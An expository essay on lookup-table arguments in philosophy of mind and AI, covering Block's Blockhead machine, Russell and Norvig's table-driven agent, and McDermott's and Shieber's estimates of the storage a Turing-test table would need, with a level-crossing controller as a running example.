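# Lookup-table arguments and whether pre-specified behaviour can stand in for adaptive capability

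## What lookup tables, specifications and adaptation are

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input, or each possible history of inputs, with one response. A machine that runs on such a table finds the entry that matches its input and gives the stored response, without working anything out. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have used enormous imaginary tables to ask what intelligence is. If a table held the right response to every situation a machine could meet, the machine could act as an intelligent agent does just by retrieving entries. Some conclude that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Others answer that no such table could exist, or that intelligence lies in coping with situations nobody wrote down. Safety engineers have a similar dispute over whether to fix every response of a dangerous machine before it goes into use or to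 let it adapt to what it meets.

### A table for a level crossing

The controller at a railway crossing, which has to warn road users when a train is coming, shows how the terms fit together. Railway agencies have traditionally detected trains with simple electrical circuits in three stretches of track, one on each approach and one at the crossing itself, according to a survey of warning systems from the National Academies Press. If each circuit is treated as a yes-or-no sensor for the presence of a train, the three sensors have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings, so the controller's table needs 8 rows. The most cautious table pairs "no train anywhere" with silence and the other seven readings with a warning.

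The reading "train on the east approach only" fits both a train arriving from the east and a train from the west that has cleared the road and is leaving. A controller that used only the current reading would keep the signal on for the departing train, and drivers would soon complain. Real controllers use memory to distinguish the two cases. The patent *Controlling apparatus for highway crossing signals* describes a "stick relay", a switch that holds its position after the event that moved it is over. The relay normally keeps the signal off while a train moves away. It also starts the signal if the track circuits fail to return to normal once the train has gone.

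So the right response depends on the history, which means everything the system has received and done so far in an episode of use. If the controller responds to its last three readings, its table needs 8^3 = 512 rows. Four of them might look like this:

| Last three readings, oldest first | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| clear; clear; east approach | A train is arriving from the east | Warn |
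| west approach; crossing; east approach | A train from the west has passed and is leaving | Stay silent |
| east approach; crossing; crossing | A train is standing across the road | Warn |
| crossing; east approach; clear | A train has left | Stay silent |

If the response can depend on the last 60 readings (one minute at one reading per second), the table needs 8^60 rows, or about 1.5 × 10^54. The stick relay does much the same job by storing a single yes-or-no value.

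A policy is a rule that assigns a response to every history, however the machine stores or computes it. A relay and a gigantic table can therefore implement the same policy. The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action. The policy is deterministic if, for every history, it gives one action probability 1.

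Many useful policies ignore most of the history. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats history-dependent policies as the most general kind and policies that use only the current observation as a subset. Theorists have proved that a policy from this subset can do as well as any other if, roughly, the current observation carries everything relevant about the past and the environment's rules stay the same. The crossing fails the first condition because a single reading does not include the train's direction.

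### Why every policy has a table

If there are k possible inputs at each step and the episode lasts T steps, there are k^T full histories. The table also needs rows for the shorter histories, which brings the total to k + k^2 + … + k^T, but for any k of 2 or more this is less than twice k^T. The machine's own past responses add no rows if its policy is deterministic, because the inputs so far already determine them, as McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

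All these numbers are finite, however large, so with finitely many possible inputs and a fixed time limit, one can write every policy as a finite table that maps histories to responses.

A lookup table can also represent the policy of a system that learns. Suppose the crossing controller disregards the west sensor after its third false alarm, meaning a report of a train that never reaches the road. The controller changes during use, so it may respond to the same reading with a warning on Monday and with silence on Friday. The corresponding table doesn't change, because from the start it contained a row marked "warn" for histories with two false alarms and a row marked "stay silent" for histories with three.

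The general proof starts with a learning system that has initial internal parameters θ0. After each input x, the system updates its parameters by a rule U, so that θt = U(θt−1, xt), and responds by a rule f, so that its action is f(θt). Substituting backwards shows that θt depends only on θ0 and the inputs x1 to xt. Since θ0, U and f are fixed, the response is a function of the input history, and a function on a finite set can be written as a table. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same idea when it defines a learning algorithm as a sequence of policies, one per episode, each a function of everything that happened in earlier episodes. The table for such a system must be indexed by the history of its whole working life.

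Without a time limit, the table would be infinite. The requirement of finitely many inputs is easier to meet than it sounds, because digital sensors can produce only finitely many distinct readings. If a system acts partly by chance, the table's rows must hold probabilities, as in Leike's definition, and there must be some way of drawing from them. If an engineer installs new software partway through, that change must also count as an input, because otherwise the table describes only the system as it was before the change.

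### The table-driven agent

The best-known version of the idea in computer science is the table-driven agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition, 2020). The agent's program adds each new "percept", the book's word for an input, to a stored list, then looks up the whole list in a table to find an action. Russell and Norvig call the approach "doomed to failure" but grant that the agent does what its designers want if the table's entries are correct.

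Their main illustration is an automated taxi. One camera with 1080 × 720 pixels, 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second produces roughly 70 megabytes a second, or about 2 × 10^12 bits an hour. The number of possible hours of video is 2 raised to that power, so the table needs over 10^600,000,000,000 entries. A table for chess, which the book calls "a tiny, well-behaved fragment of the real world", needs at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* (2010) assumed a camera producing 27 megabytes a second and gave 10^250,000,000,000 entries. Lecturers still use the example, and Drake University's course slides *Structure of Intelligent Agent* repeat the chess figure.

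The fourth edition concludes from these numbers that no physical agent could store the table, no designer would have time to create it, and no agent could learn all the right entries from experience. The third edition also makes a point that the fourth drops, which is that even when the environment is simple enough for a table of feasible size, the designer has no guidance about how to fill it in. This may be the most telling of the four points because it does not depend on the table's size. A table for a level crossing needs only eight rows, but the designer cannot determine the right entry for "train on the east approach only" without considering trains that are leaving.

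Russell and Norvig propose replacing the vast table with a smallish program. Engineers and schoolchildren once looked up square roots in long printed tables, but calculators now compute them with a five-line program for Newton's method. The chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, in an earlier edition of their book, notes that a machine with n bits of storage has 2^n possible programs. A table with N rows and two possible responses per row has 2^N versions, so programs much shorter than N bits can reproduce only a minute fraction of them. Square-root tables can be reproduced by a short program because their entries follow a pattern. Where there is such a pattern, a large table is wasteful. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* observes that, with enough entries, a table takes a longer program than computing the function does, and that even with the most efficient encoding the table still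 grows with the number of entries.

### Specified, pre-specified and adaptive

A specification states, before a system is used, what the system must do. It is complete if it determines the right response in every situation that can arise. It can be a general rule rather than a list. For example, "Warn road users whenever a train is approaching or on the crossing" is one sentence, but it applies to more histories than anyone could tabulate.

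A table can have an entry for every input and still leave open what should be done in some situations. Suppose a lorry stalls across the rails. The track circuits detect only trains, so the reading is "no train anywhere" and the table's entry is silence, but nobody has decided what the controller should do about the lorry. A table covers inputs, while a specification covers situations, and many situations can produce the same input. *Intelligent Agents* can count the taxi's possible inputs and also describe driving as a task with no limit to the novel combinations of circumstances, because the camera turns an unlimited variety of streets into a finite set of images.

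Behaviour is pre-specified if the designers settled the response to each situation before the system went into use. Adaptive capability is the ability to respond well to situations that neither the system nor its designers had met or provided for. Russell and Norvig illustrate the lack of it with the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest, because its evolved behaviour includes no response to losing the ball.

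The words "pre-specified" and "adaptive" describe where a machine's responses came from and what its designers foresaw, not how it stores its policy. Some lookup tables cannot adapt. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) describe a table-driven agent as one that maps every perceived state to the best action for that state, and such a table always gives the same response to the same input. But a table indexed by whole histories can hold everything a learner would ever do, including what it would do in circumstances its designers did not foresee. *Intelligent Agents* describes how to compile such a table, in principle, without understanding the agent, by trying every possible sequence of percepts on it and recording the actions. Whoever did this would have a complete table without having specified any of the responses.

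### Three questions that people run together

The easiest of the three questions to answer is whether a table could produce intelligent behaviour. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies the counting argument to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. People judge one another to be conscious after a short acquaintance, so Aaronson allows a generous 10^20 bits for the whole exchange. A table that gives the next reply for every possible conversation so far is then finite, and a computer could in principle run it, so anyone who thinks machines cannot pass the test has to argue from the resources they would need.

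The number of rows in the table does not determine whether it would be intelligent. In a 1956 remark that McDermott quotes, the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy held that any definition of thinking has to take account of how the machine "arrives at its responses". If they were right, two machines could have exactly the same policy even though only one of them thinks. The standard test case is a conversation machine that runs on a table, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981.

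The remaining question is whether anyone could write the table, or a program to replace it. Aaronson distinguishes the resources needed to run such a program from those needed to find it. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the possibility that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist even if finding it took exponentially growing resources. The human brain could then be simulated efficiently, but perhaps not by any program that humans could write.

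Outside philosophy, writing the table is what matters, because safety authorities ask engineers for something very similar. To certify a system is to approve formally that it meets stated requirements. If the system's failure could kill people, the authority needs to know both what it will do and what it ought to do. A table with correct entries would show both. An inspector can read 8 rows, but nobody can read 8^60, so engineers write a short rule and argue that it gives the right response across all the histories. The patent *Fail-safe Solid State Highway Crossing Protection Apparatus*, for example, sets out the logic of a conventional crossing as Boolean formulas, which are statements built from "and", "or" and "not". No one has a comparable formula for a taxi in city traffic. The practical question is whether anyone can say beforehand what the right entries are and, if not, what evidence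 could replace reading them.

Block and those who follow him hold that a lookup table could act intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour alone never proves a mind. Their critics reply that such a table could not exist in a universe like this one, or that if it did, nobody would be justified in calling it mindless. On another view, intelligence is the ability to handle situations nobody specified in advance, so no list of foreseen cases amounts to intelligence, however long it is. Some engineers would certify only fixed, pre-specified behaviour within stated operating conditions. Others would accept systems that adapt, provided someone keeps the evidence for their safety up to date while they operate.

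## The argument that a table could act intelligently without intelligence

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could keep up any hour-long typed conversation just by searching a list. Philosophers have nicknamed the machine Blockhead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present it as a decisive objection to treating the Turing test as proof of a mind. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not whatever makes one person cleverer than another.

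### The view Block attacks

Behaviourists hold that to have a mind is to behave, or tend to behave, in certain ways. Block wanted to refute the best behaviourist account of intelligence, so he built it himself by fixing flaws in the Turing test.

If "intelligent" means "passes the test", it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck. Block therefore changes the definition from passing the test to being disposed to pass it. Next he removes the human judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, for example, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so that a sentence containing "father" drew a stock remark about fathers. The program needs only two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so as to talk to it in private. Block replaces the judge's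 opinion with the requirement that replies be "sensible". He doubts that anyone can define the word without presupposing intelligence, but he grants behaviourists a definition for the sake of argument. Finally, he replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because people who are paralysed, or who choose to play dumb, are still intelligent.

On the resulting view, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". So a system must be able to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might have typed, not just to what the interrogator did type.

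This view survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain without ever showing it, and others who show every sign of pain but feel none. An actor who feigns stupidity still has the capacity to talk sense, so he is not a counterexample. In the opposite case, it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block agrees that this seems impossible, but he describes a machine that acts intelligently without having intelligence.

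### How the machine works

A string of sentences is typable if a person could type it within an hour. Because a keyboard has finitely many keys and people type at limited speed, the set of typable strings is finite, though enormous. Block calls a typable string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. His standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense". In principle, a large, clever and very well-funded team could list all the sensible strings and record them on tape.

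When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up. At each turn it matches the whole conversation so far, so it is a table indexed by conversation histories.

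Block also describes a smaller version shaped like a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on, so that every path down the tree is a conversation. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers need a definite character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose errant nephew has brought her in to answer silly questions. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later version of the argument, renames her Aunt Bubbles and gives sample entries. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply is "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge types a row of alternating x's and y's, she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

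Each table entry must include the time at which every character should appear, as well as the words themselves. As McDermott points out, Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed.

If the programmers do their job properly, this machine has the capacity that behaviourists were supposed to identify with intelligence. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

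### The argument in steps

Alan Turing offered his test only as a sufficient condition for thinking and accepted that an intelligent machine might fail it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accordingly restates Block's target as a conditional, and in that form the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every possible series of remarks is intelligent.
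2. A machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour is logically possible.
3. That machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to every series of remarks.
4. That machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore something can have the capacity without being intelligent, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. An intelligent system and an unintelligent one could therefore have exactly the same policy. The five steps don't strictly establish this, because a machine that always talks sense might still not talk exactly as any real person would. Block admits this gap and suggests closing it by having the programmers work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

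Step 2 requires only that the description of the machine contain no contradiction. The behaviourist view is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so Block thinks he can set aside the combinatorial explosion that would stop anyone from building the machine.

Step 3 does not address the time limit, and the interrogator might want to talk for longer than an hour. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for any length chosen in advance, and that people have limits too. Few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred. A critic can reply that people stop because they die or get bored, and that their grasp of language sets no limit on how long they could talk. Block concedes that this is probably a real difference. But to state it, the critic has to separate the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist cannot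 appeal to such inner mechanisms.

He adds that even an endless test might not expose a table. If human memory can hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, for example, people might never notice a machine looping back to the start of its stored conversations after a thousand years. This is a good answer to behaviourists, but the concession is important for anyone else, because people can apparently continue past any point that someone has planned for, while a finite table without loops cannot.

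The argument depends mostly on step 4, and Block's only proof of that step is his description of the machine. Shieber explains why people disagree about it. Some think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a person can have the symptoms without the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, since it is silly to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking fluency. Shieber grants that Block is right about what is logically possible.

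### Why the machine is not a two-way radio

A behaviourist might accept that the machine is stupid but deny that it has any conversational capacity of its own. A person talking over a two-way radio gets sensible replies from it, but nobody credits the radio with the ability to make them. Block accepts that the radio and his machine both convey somebody else's intelligence. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas the people who wrote the table never receive what the interrogator types and contribute only what they stored before the conversation began.

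Writing a table of replies in advance takes more work than replying live by radio. Suppose the interrogator can make only three possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts five turns. Someone on a radio has to think of five replies. Whoever writes the table has to think of 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363, and will never learn which five were used.

McDermott disputes the contrast. He imagines an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live, and then a team of actors who record replies to every possible next remark just before the judge makes one. The team can work two remarks ahead, then three, until it has recorded the entire hour in advance. When the actors are one remark ahead, the judge is plainly still talking to them after a short delay. McDermott sees no credible boundary, even a fuzzy one, beyond which a longer delay would mean that the judge is no longer talking to them. He cites Richard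 Purtill, who argued in 1971 that if a programmer writes the answers beforehand, the interrogator is choosing between two sets of human answers, one of them delivered by computer.

The boundary seems to come when the actors record the whole hour in advance, because nothing the judge types can then affect their work. Delay alone doesn't create it, since each thing the judge types still determines which replies the actors write next while they are only a few remarks ahead. Block's test was whether a signal from the interrogator reaches the authors, and only the fully recorded arrangement fails it.

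McDermott could still insist that recorded actors are actors, and disqualify the machine as a contestant. Block can answer this too, since he remarks in a footnote that a machine of the same design would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Such a machine would have no authors, so it couldn't be passing on their messages.

### From typed conversation to all behaviour

A behaviourist could also respond that intelligence shows in everything a creature does, not just in what it types. Block replies that the method requires only that the number of possible inputs in a finite time be finite. If that is true of sight, touch and the other senses, programmers could in principle use it to give a robot every behavioural capacity that people have.

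Block's empirical case is that the senses could work in steps without anyone noticing. He imagines a surface over all your sense organs that rounds every stimulus, so that a strength of 0.111… units becomes 0.11. If the steps are fine enough, Block claims, the rounding would make no difference to your mind or behaviour. He prefers a conceptual argument that needs less physiology. It involves Martians who look, act and even think like people, but whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes, yet such eyes can produce only finitely many series of pictures in a given time. An intelligent being can therefore have finitely many possible inputs, and a table can match whatever that being would do. This is enough for Block, since one unintelligent duplicate of one intelligent being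 would refute the claim that behaviour suffices for intelligence.

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) illustrate the idea with a man called Jones. The top row of their tree lists every combination of pressure, light, gravity and so on that could affect the surface of Jones's body at the first moment of his life. The next row lists what he would do in each case, and the tree continues for 150 years to be safe. Jones's Blockhead twin has the tree on a chip and would act as Jones would in every possible situation.

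McDermott finds the robot much harder to make sense of than the typing machine. If the tree includes only inputs that could physically occur, whoever builds it needs a model of everything that might affect Aunt Bertha's surroundings, from a jet passing overhead to an opponent's shots at ping-pong. If it includes every mathematically possible sequence of inputs, nearly all of them are noise, in which no pattern continues and nothing can be learned from experience. The number of possible inputs is still finite, so Block's counting argument stands. But there may be no fact about what a sensible person would do in a world of such noise, in which case no response counts as the sensible one for most of the tree.

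### Four objections and Block's replies

Block does not extend his verdict on the table to every intelligent machine, even though people design them all. He argues that an intelligent machine would presumably have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that what it did with them would be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. But if the table prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, so the programmer deserves the credit. To support the point that a machine's achievements can be its own, McDermott gives the example of game-playing programs that find forced wins their programmers could never have found.

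The reply disposes of the objection, but the pun explains less than it appears to. Block also calls the machine that arose by accident unintelligent, though no Jones deserves credit for its jokes. His considered reason is that the machine's information processing is "of the most elementary sort", which doesn't depend on where the jokes came from.

A second objection is that a table recorded last year has no good answer to a question about this week's news. Block replies that ignorance of current events is not stupidity. The programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or reprogram the machine periodically. The first option is enough, because the interrogator can tell Crusoe the news, and the table already contains a reply to anything the interrogator could type.

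Block's offer to reprogram the table is weaker. McDermott notes that a team of any realistic size would have had to start so long ago that Aunt Bertha might not know about agriculture, and he thinks Block has not considered how hard regular rebuilding would be. Rebuilding also lets the programmers take account of new events in the world, though still not of what the interrogator says. Any ability to cope with new events then belongs to the people who revise the table.

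Other critics accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent", which people ordinarily apply based on what someone can do. Block replies with a story about another Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who takes Jones for a genius will change their mind when they learn his method, which he got from a comic book. Ordinary speakers therefore already accept that a brilliant performance can be misleading, and Block has not invented a new sense of the word.

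The story does show that, but it is a poor model of the table because the grandmasters see every move they answer. Jones resembles the two-way radio. He couldn't play without the grandmasters, whereas the table would keep producing replies even if everyone who wrote it were dead. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a better chess example, in which a player owns a diagram, drawn up by grandmasters over thousands of years, that gives the best answer to every legal move at every stage. By following the diagram, this player can produce good chess against anyone while still being no good at chess.

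Block also considers what he would say if humans, himself included, turned out to work by searching strings. He compares this to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist must admit that God would then exist, but can remain an atheist. Block likewise accepts that his machine would be intelligent if human heads worked the same way, provided that "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in them. He is confident that they don't work that way, because a reader who thinks of an answer to his paper has not had both the paper and the answer implanted years ago.

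The comparison with the atheist is fair, but Block's text and footnotes do not fully agree. In a footnote, he says he would argue that string-searchers fail a minimal requirement for intelligence, just as something that turned out to be an idea could not be a tiger. If so, discovering that people are string-searchers would show that people are not intelligent, rather than that the machine is. Many readers would rather give up the claim that the machine lacks intelligence than accept that they lack it themselves.

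### What the machine lacks

Block doesn't have a theory of what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He argues that if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could reject it without having a better definition. That is a fair defence of step 4 as a counterexample, but it leaves open which other machines lack intelligence. At the end of the paper, Block suggests that a computer that predicted a person's every response from a theory of their psychology might not be thinking either. Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said this went too far.

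Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson try to explain why Blockhead is unintelligent. They first reject the explanation that its responses were all settled in advance. If determinism is true, everything anyone does was settled at the beginning of time, but people would still be intelligent. And adding random fluctuations to an irrational creature would not make it rational.

One explanation of why Blockhead isn't intelligent is that its later states depend on its earlier ones in the wrong way. What a person thinks on Tuesday depends on what they thought on Monday and on what happened to them in between. In Blockhead, Tuesday's entries were already on the chip on Monday, and Monday's events determine which entry becomes active but don't affect its contents. Blockhead's maker has to write Tuesday's entries separately, whereas a sundial's maker does nothing extra for it to work on Tuesday. This is a better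 explanation than Block's "richness", because every table lacks the kind of dependence found in a person, however large the table is and whoever filled it in.

### Whether the fault lies in the behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence but rejects his explanation. Ben-Yami attributes the lack of intelligence to the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes, and so argues that Block has failed to show that inner processes matter to the concept of a mind, and that his example even supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that there may be "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

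A behaviourist who denies that Block's machine is intelligent must find some way in which it behaves differently from an intelligent speaker. The transcript contains no such difference, because Block stipulated that the machine has a sensible reply to every remark the interrogator makes or might have made. The behaviourist could look instead at the connection between words and things. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue, about a different thought experiment, that a system that responds only to sentences does not understand the word "book", because it can't respond appropriately to a book. Similarly, Block's Aunt Bertha machine can type remarks about umbrellas but can't pick one up. If understanding a language includes dealing with the things its words stand for, a behaviourist can fault the machine's use of language without knowing how it works inside.

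Ben-Yami's objection is strong against a machine that only types, but weak against the robot, which would open its umbrella when the rain started. A behaviourist could point out that the robot's actions come from a record somebody made earlier, but that is a fact about how the actions are produced, which is the sort of fact Block says is relevant. The objection could still be defended by denying that the robot is possible even in principle. McDermott's worries about the robot's inputs give some reason to deny this, though not a conclusive one.

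### Where the right replies come from

Filling a table's input column takes a very different kind of work from filling its response column. In a forum comment posted as NedBlock (2010), Block explained how to fill the input column. The programmers don't have to think of every theory that a judge might bring up, because "that is accomplished by exhaustion". A mechanical list of every string of letters that a judge could type will include a description of a laser and a description of a similar device that would break the laws of physics.

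Listing the possible devices doesn't reveal which one would work. Block says that the programmers should respond to each string as an intelligent person would, so filling in the response column requires all the intelligence the machine will later display. He also makes the task easier by choosing conversation, because Aunt Bertha can refer the judge to her nephew when the subject is relativity and still give a sensible answer. A table of medical treatments could not rely on such answers.

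In the 1981 paper, the machine's success depends on the programmers having "done their job properly". Block can assume they have, because he is refuting a claim about a concept and needs only a table that could exist without contradiction. If he is right that the machine lacks intelligence, then behaviour is not enough for intelligence. But he starts from a complete specification of sensible conversation and gives no reason to think anyone could write one, for conversation or for any other behaviour.

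## The objections that the table could not exist, or would not be mindless

Block needed the table only to be logically possible, and he thought it would obviously have no mind. Critics have attacked both points. Some have calculated how much the table would have to store and concluded that no machine that passes a real test could be using one. McDermott accepts for the sake of argument that the table could exist, but asks how the right replies could have got into it. He thinks the best answer makes it hard to call the table mindless.

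### How many rows a conversation needs

McDermott starts by counting what a judge could type in a single turn. He allows 500 characters, each of them a space or one of 94 visible symbols, which gives 95^500 or about 7.3 × 10^988 possible messages. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so he then limits the judge to messages of at most 85 words in total, built from the 10,000 most common English words, with up to 40 characters for invented words such as names, and 10 punctuation marks. By his "extremely crude" estimate, about 3.3 × 10^367 messages remain.

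For comparison, McDermott divides the observable universe into cubes whose sides are one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, which physicists generally treat as the smallest meaningful distance. There are about 2 × 10^185 of these cubes, and each would have to hold more than 10^182 rows to store just the first turn.

McDermott assumes about 50 exchanges in an hour, so he raises the figure for one turn, 10^367, to the 50th power. He prints the total as 10^17,500, but it should be 10^18,350. The slip doesn't affect his argument, because the table for one turn would already be too large for the universe. Even the corrected total is too low, because it ignores the timing of the judge's typing. A judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. To answer, the table would need a separate row for every rhythm in which someone could type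 a sentence.

Block made a much smaller estimate in 1981. He took the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. This leaves out conversations in which the judge types nonsense, which Block's machine is meant to handle, but even without them the table would be far too large to build.

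Block looked for ways to shrink the table. He suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or letting Aunt Bertha misread questions and ramble, as most people would in a long test. McDermott does not allow such reductions. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs one set of later rows for Pradeep, another for Fred, and another for every other possible name. A programmer could merge them all by storing the name in one memory location and printing it on request. But then the machine has a memory and a rule for using it, much as the stick relay at the level crossing replaces a minute's worth of rows with one stored value. Each such change makes the machine less like a table, so nobody can assume that the smaller version is as stupid as the original. Block concedes that tricks only postpone the explosion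 in the table's size, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence."

### A table that runs out after 37 seconds

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, instead starts with all the storage the universe could offer and calculates how long a conversation it would cover.

He supposes that every Planck-sized cube in the observable universe can hold one bit, which gives about 5 × 10^183 bits. He assumes a somewhat smaller universe than McDermott does. A conversation that carries n bits of information is one of 2^n possible conversations. Even if each takes up only one bit of storage, which is far too little for a real reply, the table is full when n is about 610. English carries roughly 5 bits a word and people speak about 200 words a minute, so speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. The table could therefore cover only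 about 36.6 seconds of conversation.

Extra storage buys hardly any extra time, because each further bit of conversation doubles the size of the table. Shieber's calculations for other cases show how little the answer moves:

| What the table can use | Longest test it can cover |
|---|---|
| The whole observable universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
| Only storage near enough for a signal to arrive before the test ends | 27.1 seconds |
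| The same, if surface area limits storage | 18.1 seconds |
| A machine the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row is based on a storage density that engineers might recognise. At 200 words a minute, 5.6 seconds is enough for about 19 words.

Leaving gaps in the table doesn't help much either. A table that covered only one conversation in a million could handle conversations just 20 bits, or 1.2 seconds, longer. Even if physicists had underestimated the universe's storage by 1,000 orders of magnitude, a case Shieber considers in his 2007 paper, the table would run out after about 800 words, or four minutes.

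Shieber's and McDermott's figures are closer than they seem. At 16.7 bits a second, an hour of talk contains 60,000 bits, so there are about 10^18,000 possible hour-long conversations. McDermott reached nearly the same number by counting possible messages, whereas Shieber used a measure of how predictable English is.

### What a longer test is evidence of

No judge can try every conversation, so a machine with a small table might pass by luck if its table contained the conversations the judge chose. Shieber's 2007 paper deals with this by treating the Turing test as an interactive proof. In this procedure from computer science, a checker puts random questions to someone who claims an ability, until luck can no longer plausibly explain the right answers.

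Here a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge draws k conversations at random, a machine without that capacity has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of doing well in three quarters of them. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000 tests. A machine that passes many random one-minute tests therefore almost certainly has sensible replies to at least half of all possible one-minute conversations, and a table holding that many replies would not fit in the universe. Shieber concludes that passing is overwhelming evidence that the machine has not memorised its replies.

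The evidence is this strong only if the judge chooses the questions independently of the machine. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive but shows very little about how the program would reply on other topics. People who only read the transcript can't tell whether this happened, so the test can convince the judge without convincing anyone else.

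Shieber needs a further premise to get from "not memorised" to "intelligent". He proposes that anything with the general capacity is intelligent if its storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar proposal in 1981, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed it on him. He first answered that the proposal concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. Block is right, but Shieber can accept this, because he argues that the laws of physics allow a judge to detect this inner property from outside.

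Block also imagined a computer that tracks every particle in a person's body and works out what the person would do next. It could run for a decade by repeatedly solving the same equations, without needing vastly more storage. Block thinks this computer arguably isn't intelligent, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete. Still, the example shows that Shieber has excluded only one kind of unintelligent machine, and Shieber claims only to have answered Block.

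### When logical possibility is enough

Block's first answer to the objection from size is that his machine only has to be logically possible.

He then suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe can be divided without end, a given space there could store unlimited information, and the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head. Creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber rejected this in 2007, citing the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity. Under this principle, the surface area of a region limits the information inside it, however finely matter divides. For the observable universe the limit is about 10^120 bits, far below the figure used to calculate the 37 seconds.

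Block has another defence that works even if the table is physically impossible. The laws that rule out the machine concern storage and signal speed, not psychology. People with minds exactly like ours could live in a world with different physics, alongside a working table. So Block thinks the table refutes the claim that "intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation", even if that claim is meant as a law of human psychology rather than a definition.

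Block's reply works against a definition of intelligence as replying sensibly. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine that always replied sensibly would be a contradiction, regardless of the size of the universe.

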